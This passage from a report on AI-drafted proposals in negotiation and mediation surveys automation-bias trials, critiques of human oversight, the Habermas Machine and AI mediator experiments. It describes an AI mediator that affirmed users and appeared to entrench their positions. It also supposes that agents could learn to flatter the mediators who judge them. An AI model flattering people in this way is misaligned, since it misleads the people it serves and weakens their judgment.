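The trials with language models fit an older pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

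In a national security study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were more prone to over-trust it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Beck and colleagues cite this work as evidence that task difficulty and knowledge of AI influence whether people reject or over-trust its advice. The participants were members of the public, so the results are weaker evidence about trained officers or diplomats.

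Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. People working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to beat that baseline when people were better than the AI at the task, and to fall short of it when the AI was better. A reviewer should therefore add most where she has information that the model lacks, such as the limits of a mandate.

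### Green's case against mandated oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, draws a harsher conclusion from this kind of evidence. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people can't perform the oversight expected of them. He argues that requiring it therefore gives false reassurance, making it easier for agencies to adopt faulty tools and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the harm those tools cause. Green would require an agency to show, before adopting a tool, that the tool is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight, and then to submit its case to public review.

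In the earlier arithmetic, even the over-trusting reviewer reduces flawed proposals from 20 to 12, so weak review is better than none if the system stays the same. But Green argues that having a reviewer changes which tools people are willing to use. Suppose a ministry feels safe enough with a reviewer to buy a cheaper system that produces 40 flawed proposals in 200. With a catch rate of 40%, 24 get through, compared with 20 if the ministry had used the better system without review.

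Another reply is that human oversight has purposes besides catching errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list several, including slowing a process down and making someone responsible for the result. This matters in negotiation, where the parties have to consent to a deal whether or not they are good at finding its faults, but it is no reason to assume that they will find those faults.

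The evidence on how well reviewers catch AI errors is also too mixed to fully support Green's argument. The pathologists rarely adopted the AI's mistakes, while the radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. These results weaken the claim that people cannot oversee AI, but they strengthen Green's case for testing each arrangement before relying on it.

### Measures that might improve review

A reviewer can write down her own judgment before she sees the AI's. The bakery's mediator, for example, could note a fair price and the main terms before opening the draft. The participants in *EduPanel* and in the dermatology study did this and still misjudged some of the AI's advice. So did the 185 medical students in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, who ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26, and the students did not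 reliably distinguish the AI's helpful influence from its harmful influence.

None of those three studies had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so they can't show how much an initial judgment helps. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial by Everett and colleagues that used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both uses improved diagnostic performance compared with conventional resources, which gives little reason to think the benefit depends entirely on the order. An initial judgment does at least leave evidence of how far the draft changed the reviewer's judgment.

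Warnings have better direct support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. Those physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two warnings together, so it doesn't show which one worked. In a negotiation, the other models might also share the first model's bias and rate a slanted package green.

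Explanations and better displays have helped reviewers less. *AI Consilium* also cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that showed an AI agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

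Planted errors could test the gatekeeper or keep her alert. A test needs many of them, because if she catches 14 of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. Someone also has to make sure the planted drafts never reach the parties.

Evidence is mixed on whether planted errors keep people alert. Beck and colleagues started some workers with three wrong figures and others with three right ones, and found no meaningful difference in their later performance. But those workers received no feedback. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that Shaw and Nave's participants were far more likely to override wrong advice when they were rewarded for accuracy and got immediate feedback on each answer, though faulty advice still lowered their accuracy. Beck and colleagues found no effect from a bonus alone, so a gatekeeper should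 probably be told soon afterwards which planted flaws she missed.

None of these experiments varied how many items a reviewer handled per day. Shaw and Nave tested time pressure in an experiment with 485 people, half of whom had 30 seconds per puzzle, according to PsyPost. The time limit affected performance, but faulty advice did harm with or without it. In Beck and colleagues' statistical models, workers who took longer caught more errors and also rejected more correct figures, though they had chosen their own pace. A daily cap on drafts per reviewer is a sensible precaution but still needs testing.

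Requiring reasons for rejection but not for approval can backfire. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, half the workers had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the other workers, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy was similar, at 68% with the requirement and 66% without it. A gatekeeper who can pass a draft with one click but must write a paragraph to withhold it is similarly tempted to pass it. Requiring a reason for either decision might remove that temptation, although the experiment did not test this.

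The choice of reviewer may also matter. In the same experiment, workers who were sceptical of AI were more accurate overall, even though they rejected more correct figures. Adding reviewers who vote would change both rates again, and all of these measures make more work for a mediator.

### From medicine and security to negotiation

No published experiment appears to compare negotiators, neutrals and committees as reviewers of the same AI proposals. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* compared disputes with an AI mediator, a human mediator and no mediator, but it didn't test a human gatekeeper who checked the AI's messages. Pozniak and Sania call for foreign-policy tests that compare people alone, models alone and the two together. They note that governments may have run classified evaluations.

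Researchers could compare negotiators, mediators and committees directly by putting known flaws into 20 of 200 draft settlements and giving each group the full set, with the same time and documents. The difficult part would be agreeing on which of the other 180 are sound, since the parties may disagree about what makes a good deal.

Until someone runs such a test, the general tendency is safer to apply to negotiations than the percentages are. People miss errors in AI advice in many tasks, even after training and when they are free to ignore it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. Some flaws in a negotiation are very hard to verify because the information needed is confidential or concerns the future.

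The percentages depend on conditions that may not hold in a negotiation. The two physician trials put errors into half of the recommendations participants saw. If only one draft in fifty has a flaw, reviewers may be less watchful. They may also have days to read a treaty clause, while the online workers spent about a minute on a table.

Negotiators also have a stake in the outcome. Unlike a radiologist, who gains nothing from a wrong suggestion, the builder gains if the bakery's lawyer overlooks a clause that favours him. The other side acts as a second reader with a strong motive to look for errors, but only those that hurt its own client. The builder has good reason to keep quiet about an error that favours him.

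## Can negotiators review the AI's proposals themselves?

In the simplest arrangement, the negotiators read everything the AI system produces and decide for themselves what to use. They will miss some flaws, as other reviewers do, but they have advantages over anyone who might read the proposals for them.

### The case for showing negotiators everything

The bakery owner's lawyer knows things that aren't in any document. Suppose the owner mentioned on the phone that she plans to sell the second shop. The lawyer can see at once that giving the builder first refusal on its kitchen might get in the way of the sale. A gatekeeper would have to think to ask her about her plans.

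*ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do* (Ma, Mei and colleagues, 2024) reports similar examples from humanitarian negotiators, who seek access to people in need of aid in conflict zones. One who works in Japan said that ChatGPT might advise a charity to seek public support for a project. That might work in the United States or Europe, but the negotiator's colleagues would all know that it wouldn't in Japan, where people distrust nonprofits. Another negotiator might write down only two points after a phone call, so most of the conversation never reaches the model.

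Negotiators also answer to their principals. If the owner asks why nobody suggested hiring another firm for the repair, her lawyer can't explain the decision without having seen that option. Ma and colleagues' participants said they would be fully responsible for anything they took from ChatGPT, but could share some of the responsibility for advice from a manager or colleague. Having another person screen the AI's proposals can therefore make it less clear who is responsible for a bad deal.

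If the negotiators see every proposal, no third person gains power over which ones they can choose from. In the supply contract example, company B's negotiators only needed to see the full list, without any special skill, to avoid the deal that the gatekeeper steered them into.

All of this assumes the tool's output contains nothing its readers shouldn't know. The mediator's draft at $9,100 reveals what the builder told her in caucus, and deleting the figure after the owner's lawyer has read it doesn't help. Negotiators can safely read everything their own side's private tool produces, but they can safely read a shared tool's output only if each side would accept the other guessing what it typed in.

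### Lone negotiators and lead negotiators

The builder represents himself, so he would write the prompt, read the draft and decide what to send. If he forgets to ask for a limit on his warranty, he probably won't notice that the draft lacks one. The model may not remind him either. Ma and colleagues' participants complained that ChatGPT answered confidently from whatever information it had instead of asking for what was missing, as a colleague would.

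A lead negotiator who reviews the AI's proposals for her team has colleagues who can catch her omissions, but she also decides which proposals they see. Suppose company A's team consists of a sales manager, an engineer and a lawyer, and the sales manager runs the AI tool. Her bonus depends on signing the contract this quarter. She drops a package with a later delivery date because it would take longer to agree on, although the engineer knows the factory can't meet the earlier date. Everyone on the team wants A to do well, but the engineer is in much the same position as company B was, choosing from a list that someone with different priorities has shortened.

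The sales manager could reasonably send everyone the whole output if it contained six packages, but not if it contained two hundred. One participant in Ma and colleagues' study suggested a more practical approach, in which the negotiator would use the researchers' planning tool to discuss the limits of a deal with the organisation that set the mandate, and ChatGPT alone for tactics, which the organisation left to the negotiator. Similarly, a lead negotiator could discard tactical suggestions on her own and pass on any package that affects the limits of the mandate or a colleague's area of work.

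### What humanitarian negotiators wanted from AI

Ma and colleagues collected 30 survey responses through a network of frontline negotiators and interviewed 14 of the respondents. Another 18 people took part in online sessions of about an hour. Each spent up to 20 minutes planning a negotiation with ChatGPT, using an anonymised file from a real case. They then planned a second case with the researchers' prototype and discussed both tools in an interview.

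The prototype ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and took the user through the preparation in steps. It first summarised the facts and norms on which the two sides agreed or disagreed, along with each side's position, reasoning and motives. The user could correct these summaries. For each issue, the prototype then listed possible outcomes in order of risk and marked where each side would walk away. It also marked each side's red line, where a compromise would bring unacceptable risk or violate a core principle such as neutrality. When the user picked an outcome, the prototype could produce an editable table of its risks, including those to field staff and the local community.

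Participants wanted options with their risks and disliked firm recommendations. One objected when ChatGPT told users what to "prioritize" and "avoid", because a negotiator might accept more risk when more lives were at stake. Ten of the 18 participants had pasted the whole case file into ChatGPT, hoping for a complete answer in one go. The results sometimes neglected basic humanitarian principles. In a hostage case, ChatGPT gave low priority to rescuing the kidnapped workers, an error that any humanitarian negotiator should notice.

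The negotiators were less worried about factual errors than the researchers expected. They already check information with colleagues and people on the ground, and said they would do the same with AI output. One said that a dispute over a fact does little harm because the talks bring it into the open. This negotiator would worry if both sides believed they agreed on a fact when they didn't. A list of agreed facts like the one at the start of the prototype could cause this if it includes something the other side disputes.

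One participant doubted that governments would be pleased to learn that someone was using AI to negotiate for them. Another worried about confidentiality at first but grew comfortable enough to paste transcripts into the AI, though not security protocols. Several thought experienced negotiators would spot mistakes but novices might not. One compared the tools to satellite navigation, which gets drivers to the right place without their noticing the roads.

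The study is good evidence of what these negotiators want, but it can't show how well they review AI proposals, because the researchers didn't plant errors or count how many the participants caught. The participants' confidence in their own checking is weak evidence, since Shaw and Nave found that using a chatbot made people more confident even when it misled them. Ma and colleagues also say that further research must establish whether negotiators can avoid relying on AI too much. All the participants used the prototype second, after 20 minutes of practice on a similar task, and none of them took either plan into a real negotiation.

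### An AI mediator with no one in between

Some researchers have let AI systems make suggestions directly to the parties. In the experiment reported in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, 164 people each played an online seller in a dispute with a buyer, played by GPT-4o, who claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey. An AI system mediated for 55 of the sellers, a human mediated for 50, and 59 had no mediator.

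The two sides argued over a refund, the bad reviews they had posted about each other, and apologies. Before the talks, each seller divided 100 points among these issues to show how much each mattered, and could earn a bonus for getting what they had said they wanted. Both kinds of mediator could see both parties' points. In the AI condition, a small model read every new message and rated the need to step in from 1 to 10. If the rating was above 7, a larger model wrote a message that went straight into the chat.

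Sellers expressed less negative emotion after the AI mediator's messages, with their average score falling from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The human mediators' messages had no significant effect. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, and the humans at 7% of theirs. One of the AI's messages offered the parties a choice between two complete deals, while a human mediator told them only that both would have to compromise.

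The effect on outcomes was less clear. Talks collapsed in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one, but differences of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.53). When the parties' priorities differed enough to leave room for trades, the AI seemed to help them gain more in total than the human mediators did, though this result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

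The human mediators were online workers with no professional training, so the experiment doesn't show that AI outperforms professional mediators. Another language model scored the emotions, and its ratings matched people's only moderately for anger and hardly at all for fear. The mediators also started with an accurate list of what each side wanted, which a real mediator has to learn from people who may be bluffing.

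Nobody tested whether the sellers could recognise a bad suggestion, which is the most important gap on the question of review. One of the AI's deals included a 20% store credit, which wasn't among the refund options in the exercise. A real seller would have to work out the cost of such a credit while arguing with a buyer who was waiting for a reply.

### The Habermas Machine

An AI system can also filter its own proposals before anyone sees them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a system from Google DeepMind that does this for group statements on political questions. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works as follows:

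1. About five people each write a private paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the group, for example 32.
3. A second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The program counts these predicted rankings as votes in an election and returns the top candidate, or a few of them.
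5. The participants rank the statements they receive, and each writes a private critique of the winner.
6. The machine drafts and filters again using the critiques. The participants rank the new statements and finally choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The simulated election uses a ranked-choice voting rule, which prevents several nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote and letting a less popular one win. A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed.

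To compare the machine with people, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement their group preferred. The groups still preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, which helped their ratings, but participants agreed with them more even after the researchers controlled for length. As in the jersey dispute, the human mediators weren't professionals, and they couldn't revise their statements after a round of critiques.

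The critiques are the best evidence that people can improve AI text when they receive it directly. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have liked a text more because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the new statements ignored the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that used their critiques higher than those that didn't.

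No person reads the 32 drafts and picks one, but the designers decide how the machine picks. Suppose three people would rate draft X at 7, 7 and 2 out of 7, and draft Y at 5 each. X wins if the ratings are added up, by 16 to 15, and it also wins a majority vote. Y wins under a rule that protects the least satisfied person. Adding up ratings and protecting the least satisfied person were both tried in an earlier version of the system. Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out that designers could change the voting rule to give minorities more weight.

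A simulated vote works less well for two parties. In the supply contract example, A and B rank the first four packages in opposite orders, so a vote between any two of those packages ends in a tie. The vote would eliminate P5 but keep P6, which A likes best and B would never sign. As with the even-handed gatekeeper, the program could drop P6 only if B was honest about its walk-away point.

The participants had less reason to lie, because they were discussing public policy and nothing binding followed from their answers. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues suggest contract negotiation as a possible use, but only if the users take part in good faith, which nobody can assume of a company with $2 million at stake.

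Later work has questioned both the goal and the amount of reading involved. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a critique by Volpe, who argues that aiming for consensus may conflict with the kind of free discussion Habermas had in mind. That objection matters less in a negotiation, where the parties usually want an agreement. In a second critique, Palomo Hernández argues that the choices of goal, training data and voting rule each reflect a view of what the discussion is for. This critique applies fully to negotiation.

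*Habermolt* (2026) lets AI representatives deliberate on participants' behalf, so that they don't have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. In a negotiation this would save the parties' time, but it would also remove the critiques that improved the Habermas Machine's statements.

### Too many proposals

Negotiators who see every proposal may have more to read than they can manage. At 15 minutes each, 200 proposals would take 50 hours. A single proposal can also be hard to judge if it covers many issues.

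Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *From Overload to Convergence*, had 32 people negotiate a rental agreement as tenants with an AI landlord over one, three, five or seven issues. Each issue had seven possible outcomes, so three issues allowed 343 different packages and seven allowed 823,543. Without help, the tenants' results held steady up to three issues and then fell sharply. Splitting the difference also didn't produce the highest combined score. On utilities, for example, the middle option gave the two sides 120 points in total, while a less obvious one gave them 135.

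In half of the conditions, the tenants also had a visual aid that used the landlord's offers to estimate which terms the landlord might accept. It displayed the likely area of agreement as a heat map and showed how far the two sides had converged. The tenants did better with this aid, especially when there were many issues, though the talks took longer. The experiment tested bargaining with an AI opponent, not reviewing AI drafts, and judging a finished package may be easier than building one. But both tasks require a negotiator to keep the same trade-offs in mind.

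The negotiator could deal with overload by asking the tool to list the most promising packages first. This differs from withholding the rest, because she can open them whenever she likes. But she may never do so if she is like the Pocket Negotiator's users, who favoured the easiest clicks. She should at least choose the sorting rule herself and look at a few packages from the bottom of the list.

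### Hearing one's own position back

A negotiator who writes the prompt may get back a better-argued version of what she already believes. At a Moscow conference in November 2026, Kirill Dmitriev, the Russian president's special envoy for investment and economic cooperation, described a way of working that carries this risk. According to *AI assists in preparing for talks*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, he said a user can show an AI system what a diplomatic agreement might look like, get its feedback, and then ask how the agreement could better reflect Russia's position.

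Dmitriev also said people should check the results every time. Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower* quotes him as saying "Trust, but verify" and warning that it would be very dangerous to leave everything to AI. Russia, Ukraine and the United States had resumed three-way talks that month, but he did not say whether he had used AI to prepare for negotiations.

Negotiators may not correct a draft that leans too far in their own side's favour. A Russian official can verify the names, dates and treaty references, but has little reason to object to a clause that suits Russia, even if Ukraine would never accept it. The CSIS researchers noticed the contradiction over NATO in their pro-Ukrainian draft because they were studying it, but someone who wanted that deal might have overlooked it.

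Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, found signs that a flattering AI system can harden people's positions. Their system talks privately with one party before a negotiation, a stage human mediators often skip. It has four parts, all running on GPT-4o. One estimates the person's preferences and mood, another holds the conversation, a third checks each message before the person sees it, and the last writes a report for a human mediator. The system asks questions and avoids offering solutions, so it produces no settlement terms to review, but it can still affect how stubborn a person is when the proposals arrive.

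In the first experiment, 38 students prepared for a quarrel between roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty of them spoke to the AI system for eight to ten minutes and 18 spoke to a professional mediator. Both groups came away with more trust in the mediator and more confidence that everyone could benefit. The system was also better at inferring what the students wanted, with an average error of 0.61 against 0.95 for the human mediators, or 36% lower. (The measure, root mean square error, gives extra weight to large mistakes.)

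But 36.6% of the system's messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 18.9% of the human mediators' messages. Students who had spoken to the system then rated the disputed issues 0.20 points more important than before on a five-point scale, while those who had spoken to a person rated them 0.36 points less important. Bergen and Kraus interpret the increase as a sign of entrenchment. The evidence for this is modest, since the groups were small and people can care more about an issue and still be willing to trade it.

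For a second experiment with 22 other students, the researchers told the system to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask how a roommate might see things differently. The share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%. The part of the system that checks messages flagged 22.2% of them, up from 2.6% in the first experiment, when it let most through because each one looked harmless by itself. A negotiator who approves drafts one at a time could miss a slant in the same way, so she should sometimes read several together.

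The students' confidence in negotiating still rose, but their trust in the mediator no longer increased by a statistically significant amount. People may like a tool less when it argues with them. Bergen and Kraus also didn't hold the negotiation that the students had prepared for, and most of the results are the students' ratings from just after the conversation. The results therefore can't show that the human mediators, the original system or the revised one would have led to a better deal.

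Before using a draft, a negotiator can ask the tool to criticise it from the other side's position or to write the draft the other side would want. The findings support this precaution, which takes only a few minutes. Comparing the two versions should make it easier to see which clauses resulted from her own prompt. No one appears to have tested whether this helps negotiators, and the model may be wrong about the other side.

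### Unequal tools and skill

If each side reviews its own AI proposals, the side with better tools and more practice may gain an advantage. Participants in Ma and colleagues' study pointed out that many humanitarian negotiators are local staff with little training in AI, limited English and slow internet connections. They also worried that ChatGPT reflects Western views, which would make it least reliable for some of the negotiators who have the fewest colleagues to check its output. Ma and colleagues add that armed groups might start using AI and gain an edge over negotiators who don't.

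Another advantage for a state with its own models is that its delegation doesn't have to decide whether to type its walk-away point into a foreign company's chatbot. Dmitriev stressed that diplomats could use Russian models.

Better tools could also narrow the gap, and some participants thought the prototype would let less experienced negotiators produce analysis that normally takes an expert. But producing an analysis is easier than judging it, and in the mammogram study the least experienced readers suffered most from wrong suggestions. The people who most need an AI tool's help may therefore be the least able to review its output.

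Hiring a gatekeeper for each side wouldn't remove this inequality, since the richer side could hire a better one. The bakery's owner already pays a lawyer to read her drafts, while the builder would have to read his own after work. He would gain more from an agreed rule that gives both sides several days to examine any new text before they answer.

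## Should a mediator or other neutral party review the proposals?

A mediator could read the AI's drafts for both the bakery's owner and the builder, so the builder would no longer rely only on his own reading. The mediator would also know things about the dispute that neither side knows.

### What a neutral can test

Suppose the mediator's language model returns three packages. In the first, the owner pays $14,500 and the builder fixes the ventilation in January, which costs him $1,000. In the second, she pays $10,500 and he fixes it before Christmas, which costs him $3,000 because he has to turn away other work. In the third, she pays $11,000 and he fixes it in January.

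The owner would refuse the first package, because going to court would cost her only $14,000. The builder would refuse the second, which leaves him with $7,500 when he expects $8,000 from court. The third suits them both. Each side could rule out one bad package, but only the mediator, who has heard both limits in caucus, can rule out both before anyone else sees them, and she doesn't have to tell either side why.

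Who makes the offer also matters. If the owner's lawyer proposed the third package, the builder might value it less because he would wonder what she knew that he didn't. Negotiation researchers call this *reactive devaluation*, and a proposal from the mediator avoids much of it.

A mediator can also judge timing. An offer of $11,000 might insult the builder in the first hour, when he still wants his full $20,000, and seem reasonable by the evening. In *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) quote a mediator who sees parties start with fixed positions and begin to shift if the talks go well. The researchers warn that an AI agent could treat those early positions as fixed goals and so preserve what mediation is supposed to change.

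Like the even-handed gatekeeper in the supply contract example, though, she depends on the parties to state their limits honestly.

### The seabed mining model

A neutral chairman used computer analysis at the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982. One issue delegates had to settle was what companies would pay an international authority for the right to mine manganese nodules, which are lumps of metal ore on the deep ocean floor. Nobody had mined the nodules commercially, and few delegations could work out how a given fee would affect a mine's profits.

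In 1978 J. D. Nyhart and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a cost model of deep-ocean mining. A user entered assumptions about costs, metal prices and payments to the authority, and the program estimated the return on a mine. The team published it through Sea Grant, a US government research programme, so developing countries had some reason to distrust it. Quaker and Methodist groups that followed the conference arranged informal seminars where delegates could question the model's builders. Delegations eventually used the model to examine their own proposals.

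Some developing countries wanted large fees before any mining began. A calculation with invented figures shows why this could be a poor deal even for them. A payment P due in t years is worth P / (1 + r)ᵗ today to someone with a yearly discount rate of r. Suppose a mining company discounts at 15% and the authority at 5%, and they are choosing between a payment of $60 million now and one of $150 million in ten years.

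| | $60 million now | $150 million in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the company today | $60 million | $37 million |
| Value to the authority today | $60 million | $92 million |

Both sides do better with the later payment, if one ignores the risk that the mine fails before then. Delegations arguing over whether $60 million is too much could easily miss this.

Tommy Koh of Singapore, who chaired the negotiations on financial terms, used the model's results to compare proposals and prepare compromise texts, which he issued as chairman. He thus reviewed the computer's output before it influenced the final wording, much as the bakery's mediator would. The treaty let companies choose to pay a share of their profits that rose with the mine's return.

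In *The computer as mediator*, Sebenius (1982) examined four negotiations involving such models. He concluded that a model that seems independent and credible can help parties learn, set an agenda and find joint gains. It can also let a party move from an entrenched position without appearing to concede to its opponent. For example, a minister who has promised never to give up the early fee can tell his parliament that he changed his mind because of the calculations.

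Sebenius had worked with the US delegation, so he knew the seabed talks well but wasn't a detached observer. Four cases in which a model was used in negotiations also can't show how often models never get used. He thought models might be irrelevant where negotiators' basic values clash.

The end of the conference supports that doubt, because the United States refused to sign the treaty. In *The 1982 Law of the Sea Treaty*, Clingan (1986) recalls officials saying afterwards that the administration would have rejected it even if the mining industry had been satisfied. Clingan negotiated for the United States, but not in the committee that handled mining. He says the secretariat's studies and academic papers did much to help delegates handle the complexity. But nobody knew much about how deep-sea mining would work in practice, and he thought this made both sides unwilling to compromise.

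The MIT model also came with a list of assumptions, so a delegate who distrusted the assumed price of nickel could ask for another price and see how the result changed. A settlement draft from a mediator's chatbot has no such list, and the same request can produce a different draft the next day. Koh's success is therefore better evidence for giving neutrals a shared calculation that the parties can inspect than for letting them filter AI-generated text.

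### When the chair writes the text

The same conference had already shown how a neutral can misuse the power to draft. It had asked its committee chairmen to prepare negotiating texts, on the understanding that each text would include only provisions that delegates had fully discussed. Clingan thinks this step was necessary and gave the chairmen a great deal of power.

Most of them kept to the understanding, but he describes one revised text on seabed mining as a notable exception. Jens Evensen of Norway had led extensive discussions on the subject, but the text included few of their results and many provisions that nobody had negotiated. The United States hinted that it might reconsider taking part in the conference. Delegates then adopted a rule that no one person could change the text unless the delegates had agreed to the change or a debate had shown that it would probably improve the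 chances of consensus.

The headings of the treaty's articles also caused trouble. The secretariat wrote them, and delegates accepted headings such as "Transfer of technology" without discussion. Clingan, who calls this part of a US blunder, thought many of the headings provoked people with ideological objections. A mediator could make the same mistake by carefully checking the terms of an AI draft but leaving in a heading like "Repair of the builder's defective work".

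The delegates could protest because they had taken part in Evensen's discussions and could see what was missing. If a mediator deletes a package that an AI system wrote before the parties see it, they will not know that anything is missing.

### Interviews with 21 mediators

Whether mediators would want this job is a separate matter. Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed 21 professionals, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates, for about an hour each. The interviewees averaged 13.6 years' experience, and most handled workplace, family or business disputes. The researchers found them through public directories, referrals and introductions from other interviewees, and kept interviewing until no new themes came up. Two of the researchers also attended a day of mediation training.

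Sixteen of the 21 were interested in an AI co-mediator that would support a session without taking it over. They imagined it listing the issues and the interests behind them, charting each party's position, or making a suggestion when talks reached an impasse. Eight wanted help drafting agreements, which one said could take as long as seven hours. Much of this is help with organising a dispute, so it does not show that the 16 support AI-generated settlement figures.

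In one mediator's case, an AI system suggested a settlement number that anchored the negotiation and stalled progress.

A divorce mediator was more enthusiastic. She said people sometimes overestimate their chances in another process, and that as a mediator she couldn't tell them so, but an AI system could give them the odds. She also thought that pushing the parties to agree would overstep her role. These views are hard to reconcile, because if her software gives a couple discouraging odds during her session, she has still chosen to put pressure on them.

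She even imagined AI-led sessions in which she would look over transcripts and step in only if there was a problem. She would be reviewing the sessions, but the parties would see any bad proposal before she could stop it.

Mediators also disagree about how much they should steer the parties. Those who handled business and small-claims cases were more willing to recommend terms, while divorce and workplace mediators mostly helped the parties find their own. A mediator who won't suggest a settlement will probably also be uncomfortable choosing which three of five AI packages the parties may see. But some intervene when a deal looks unfair. One recalled persuading a husband who "wanted the wife on the street" to accept a fairer agreement.

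### Three imagined agents

The researchers then designed three AI agents around difficult cases from the interviews but didn't build or test them. The problems they describe are therefore ones they argue could happen, not ones they observed in use.

The planning agent would help mediators agree on a strategy before a session, then listen and privately alert anyone who strayed from it. The idea came from a dispute between two groups of students. A junior mediator who shared a language with one group slipped into Spanish slang with them and began to judge what they had done, and the other group withdrew. An alert might have stopped him in time, but it could also have interrupted him when the slang was building trust, because the agent would compare his words with a plan made before the session.

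The visualization agent comes closest to producing AI proposals as negotiators would see them. It would follow the talks and display each side's position, with a suggested point in the *zone of possible agreement*, the range of terms that both sides prefer to no deal. A business mediator described a lawyer who came to posture, so the mediator focused on the client's chief executive and finance chief instead. The agent's display might make the lawyer's extreme demand look unreasonable, but it might equally plot the demand as a genuine limit and make a deal look further away than it was.

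Suppose that in the bakery dispute, the owner's lawyer announces that her client will never pay more than $5,000, and the builder has said openly that he needs $9,000. The chart shows no overlap. The mediator knows from her caucus with the owner that the chart is wrong, but correcting it would reveal that the owner would pay more. A human gatekeeper could decide not to show the chart.

The screening agent would interview the parties separately, look for signs of violence between partners, and warn the mediator to stop if the risk seemed too high. A divorce mediator had explained that she sometimes accepts such cases because some clients knowingly give up money or rights that a court might award so they can leave a violent marriage quickly. The agent's warning could prevent these clients from leaving the way they had chosen. The agent could also mistake a calm abuser for the reasonable party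 and a frightened victim for the difficult one.

A human reviewer could make a similar mistake with a settlement draft. A careful reviewer might withhold a package that gives one spouse very little, but it may be exactly what she wants. It may also be the result of threats. The mediator has to talk to her to find out, because the text alone cannot show which is true. Even then, the mediator may miss signs of abuse. Another interviewee thought a session had gone quite well until the husband wrote to say that his wife was verbally abusive.

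Garcia Ayala and colleagues conclude that agents like these would add to mediators' work. Someone would have to plan with the agent, monitor it, explain it to the parties and sometimes overrule it. The study didn't measure how long this would take, so it doesn't show whether a mediator who saved seven hours of drafting would spend most of that time checking the agent's work.

The researchers also point out that an agent has to put somebody's values first. In a workplace dispute, for example, the employer might be paying for the mediation and want it over by Friday, while the employee wants an apology. The mediator might hope that the two can work together again, and the mediation centre might want her to follow its usual procedure. An AI system asked for "the best settlement" has to rank these aims, and the researchers argue that any ranking will go against at least one of the people or institutions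 involved.

Financial incentives could determine the ranking without anyone discussing it. If a supplier judges its agent by how satisfied mediators are, the agent may learn to agree with them. If the supplier charges per agreement, the agent may favour quick deals and the party best placed to decide quickly. Human mediators face similar pressures. A mediator who relies on lawyers for referrals has a reason to keep those lawyers happy. The parties can ask a mediator who pays her and who sends her work, and they should ask the same about her software.

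Narrower tasks would avoid some of these problems. The researchers suggest asking an agent to point out any evidence of coercion in a session, or to predict what would happen if one party refused the current terms. The mediator would then decide what the answer means and whether to share it with anyone else.

### Neutrals in peace talks

Peace mediators may have even less time to check an AI system's work. Atalan and colleagues describe teams that are often small, short of time and without enough secure analytical support. CSIS and the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference in Qatar, based their report on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts. Mediators faced the most pressure from fragmented information and the large number of actors. Worries about trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation were central to whether they would adopt AI.

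The report calls for tests designed for mediation, training and operating rules for mediators, and partnerships to provide secure tools. It recommends starting with a narrow pilot of a tool that simulates scenarios. This is a sensible place to start, because an error in a simulation that only the mediator sees is easier to correct than one in a text that armed groups have already read. But a workshop can show only what its participants think, not how many flawed proposals a mediator would catch.

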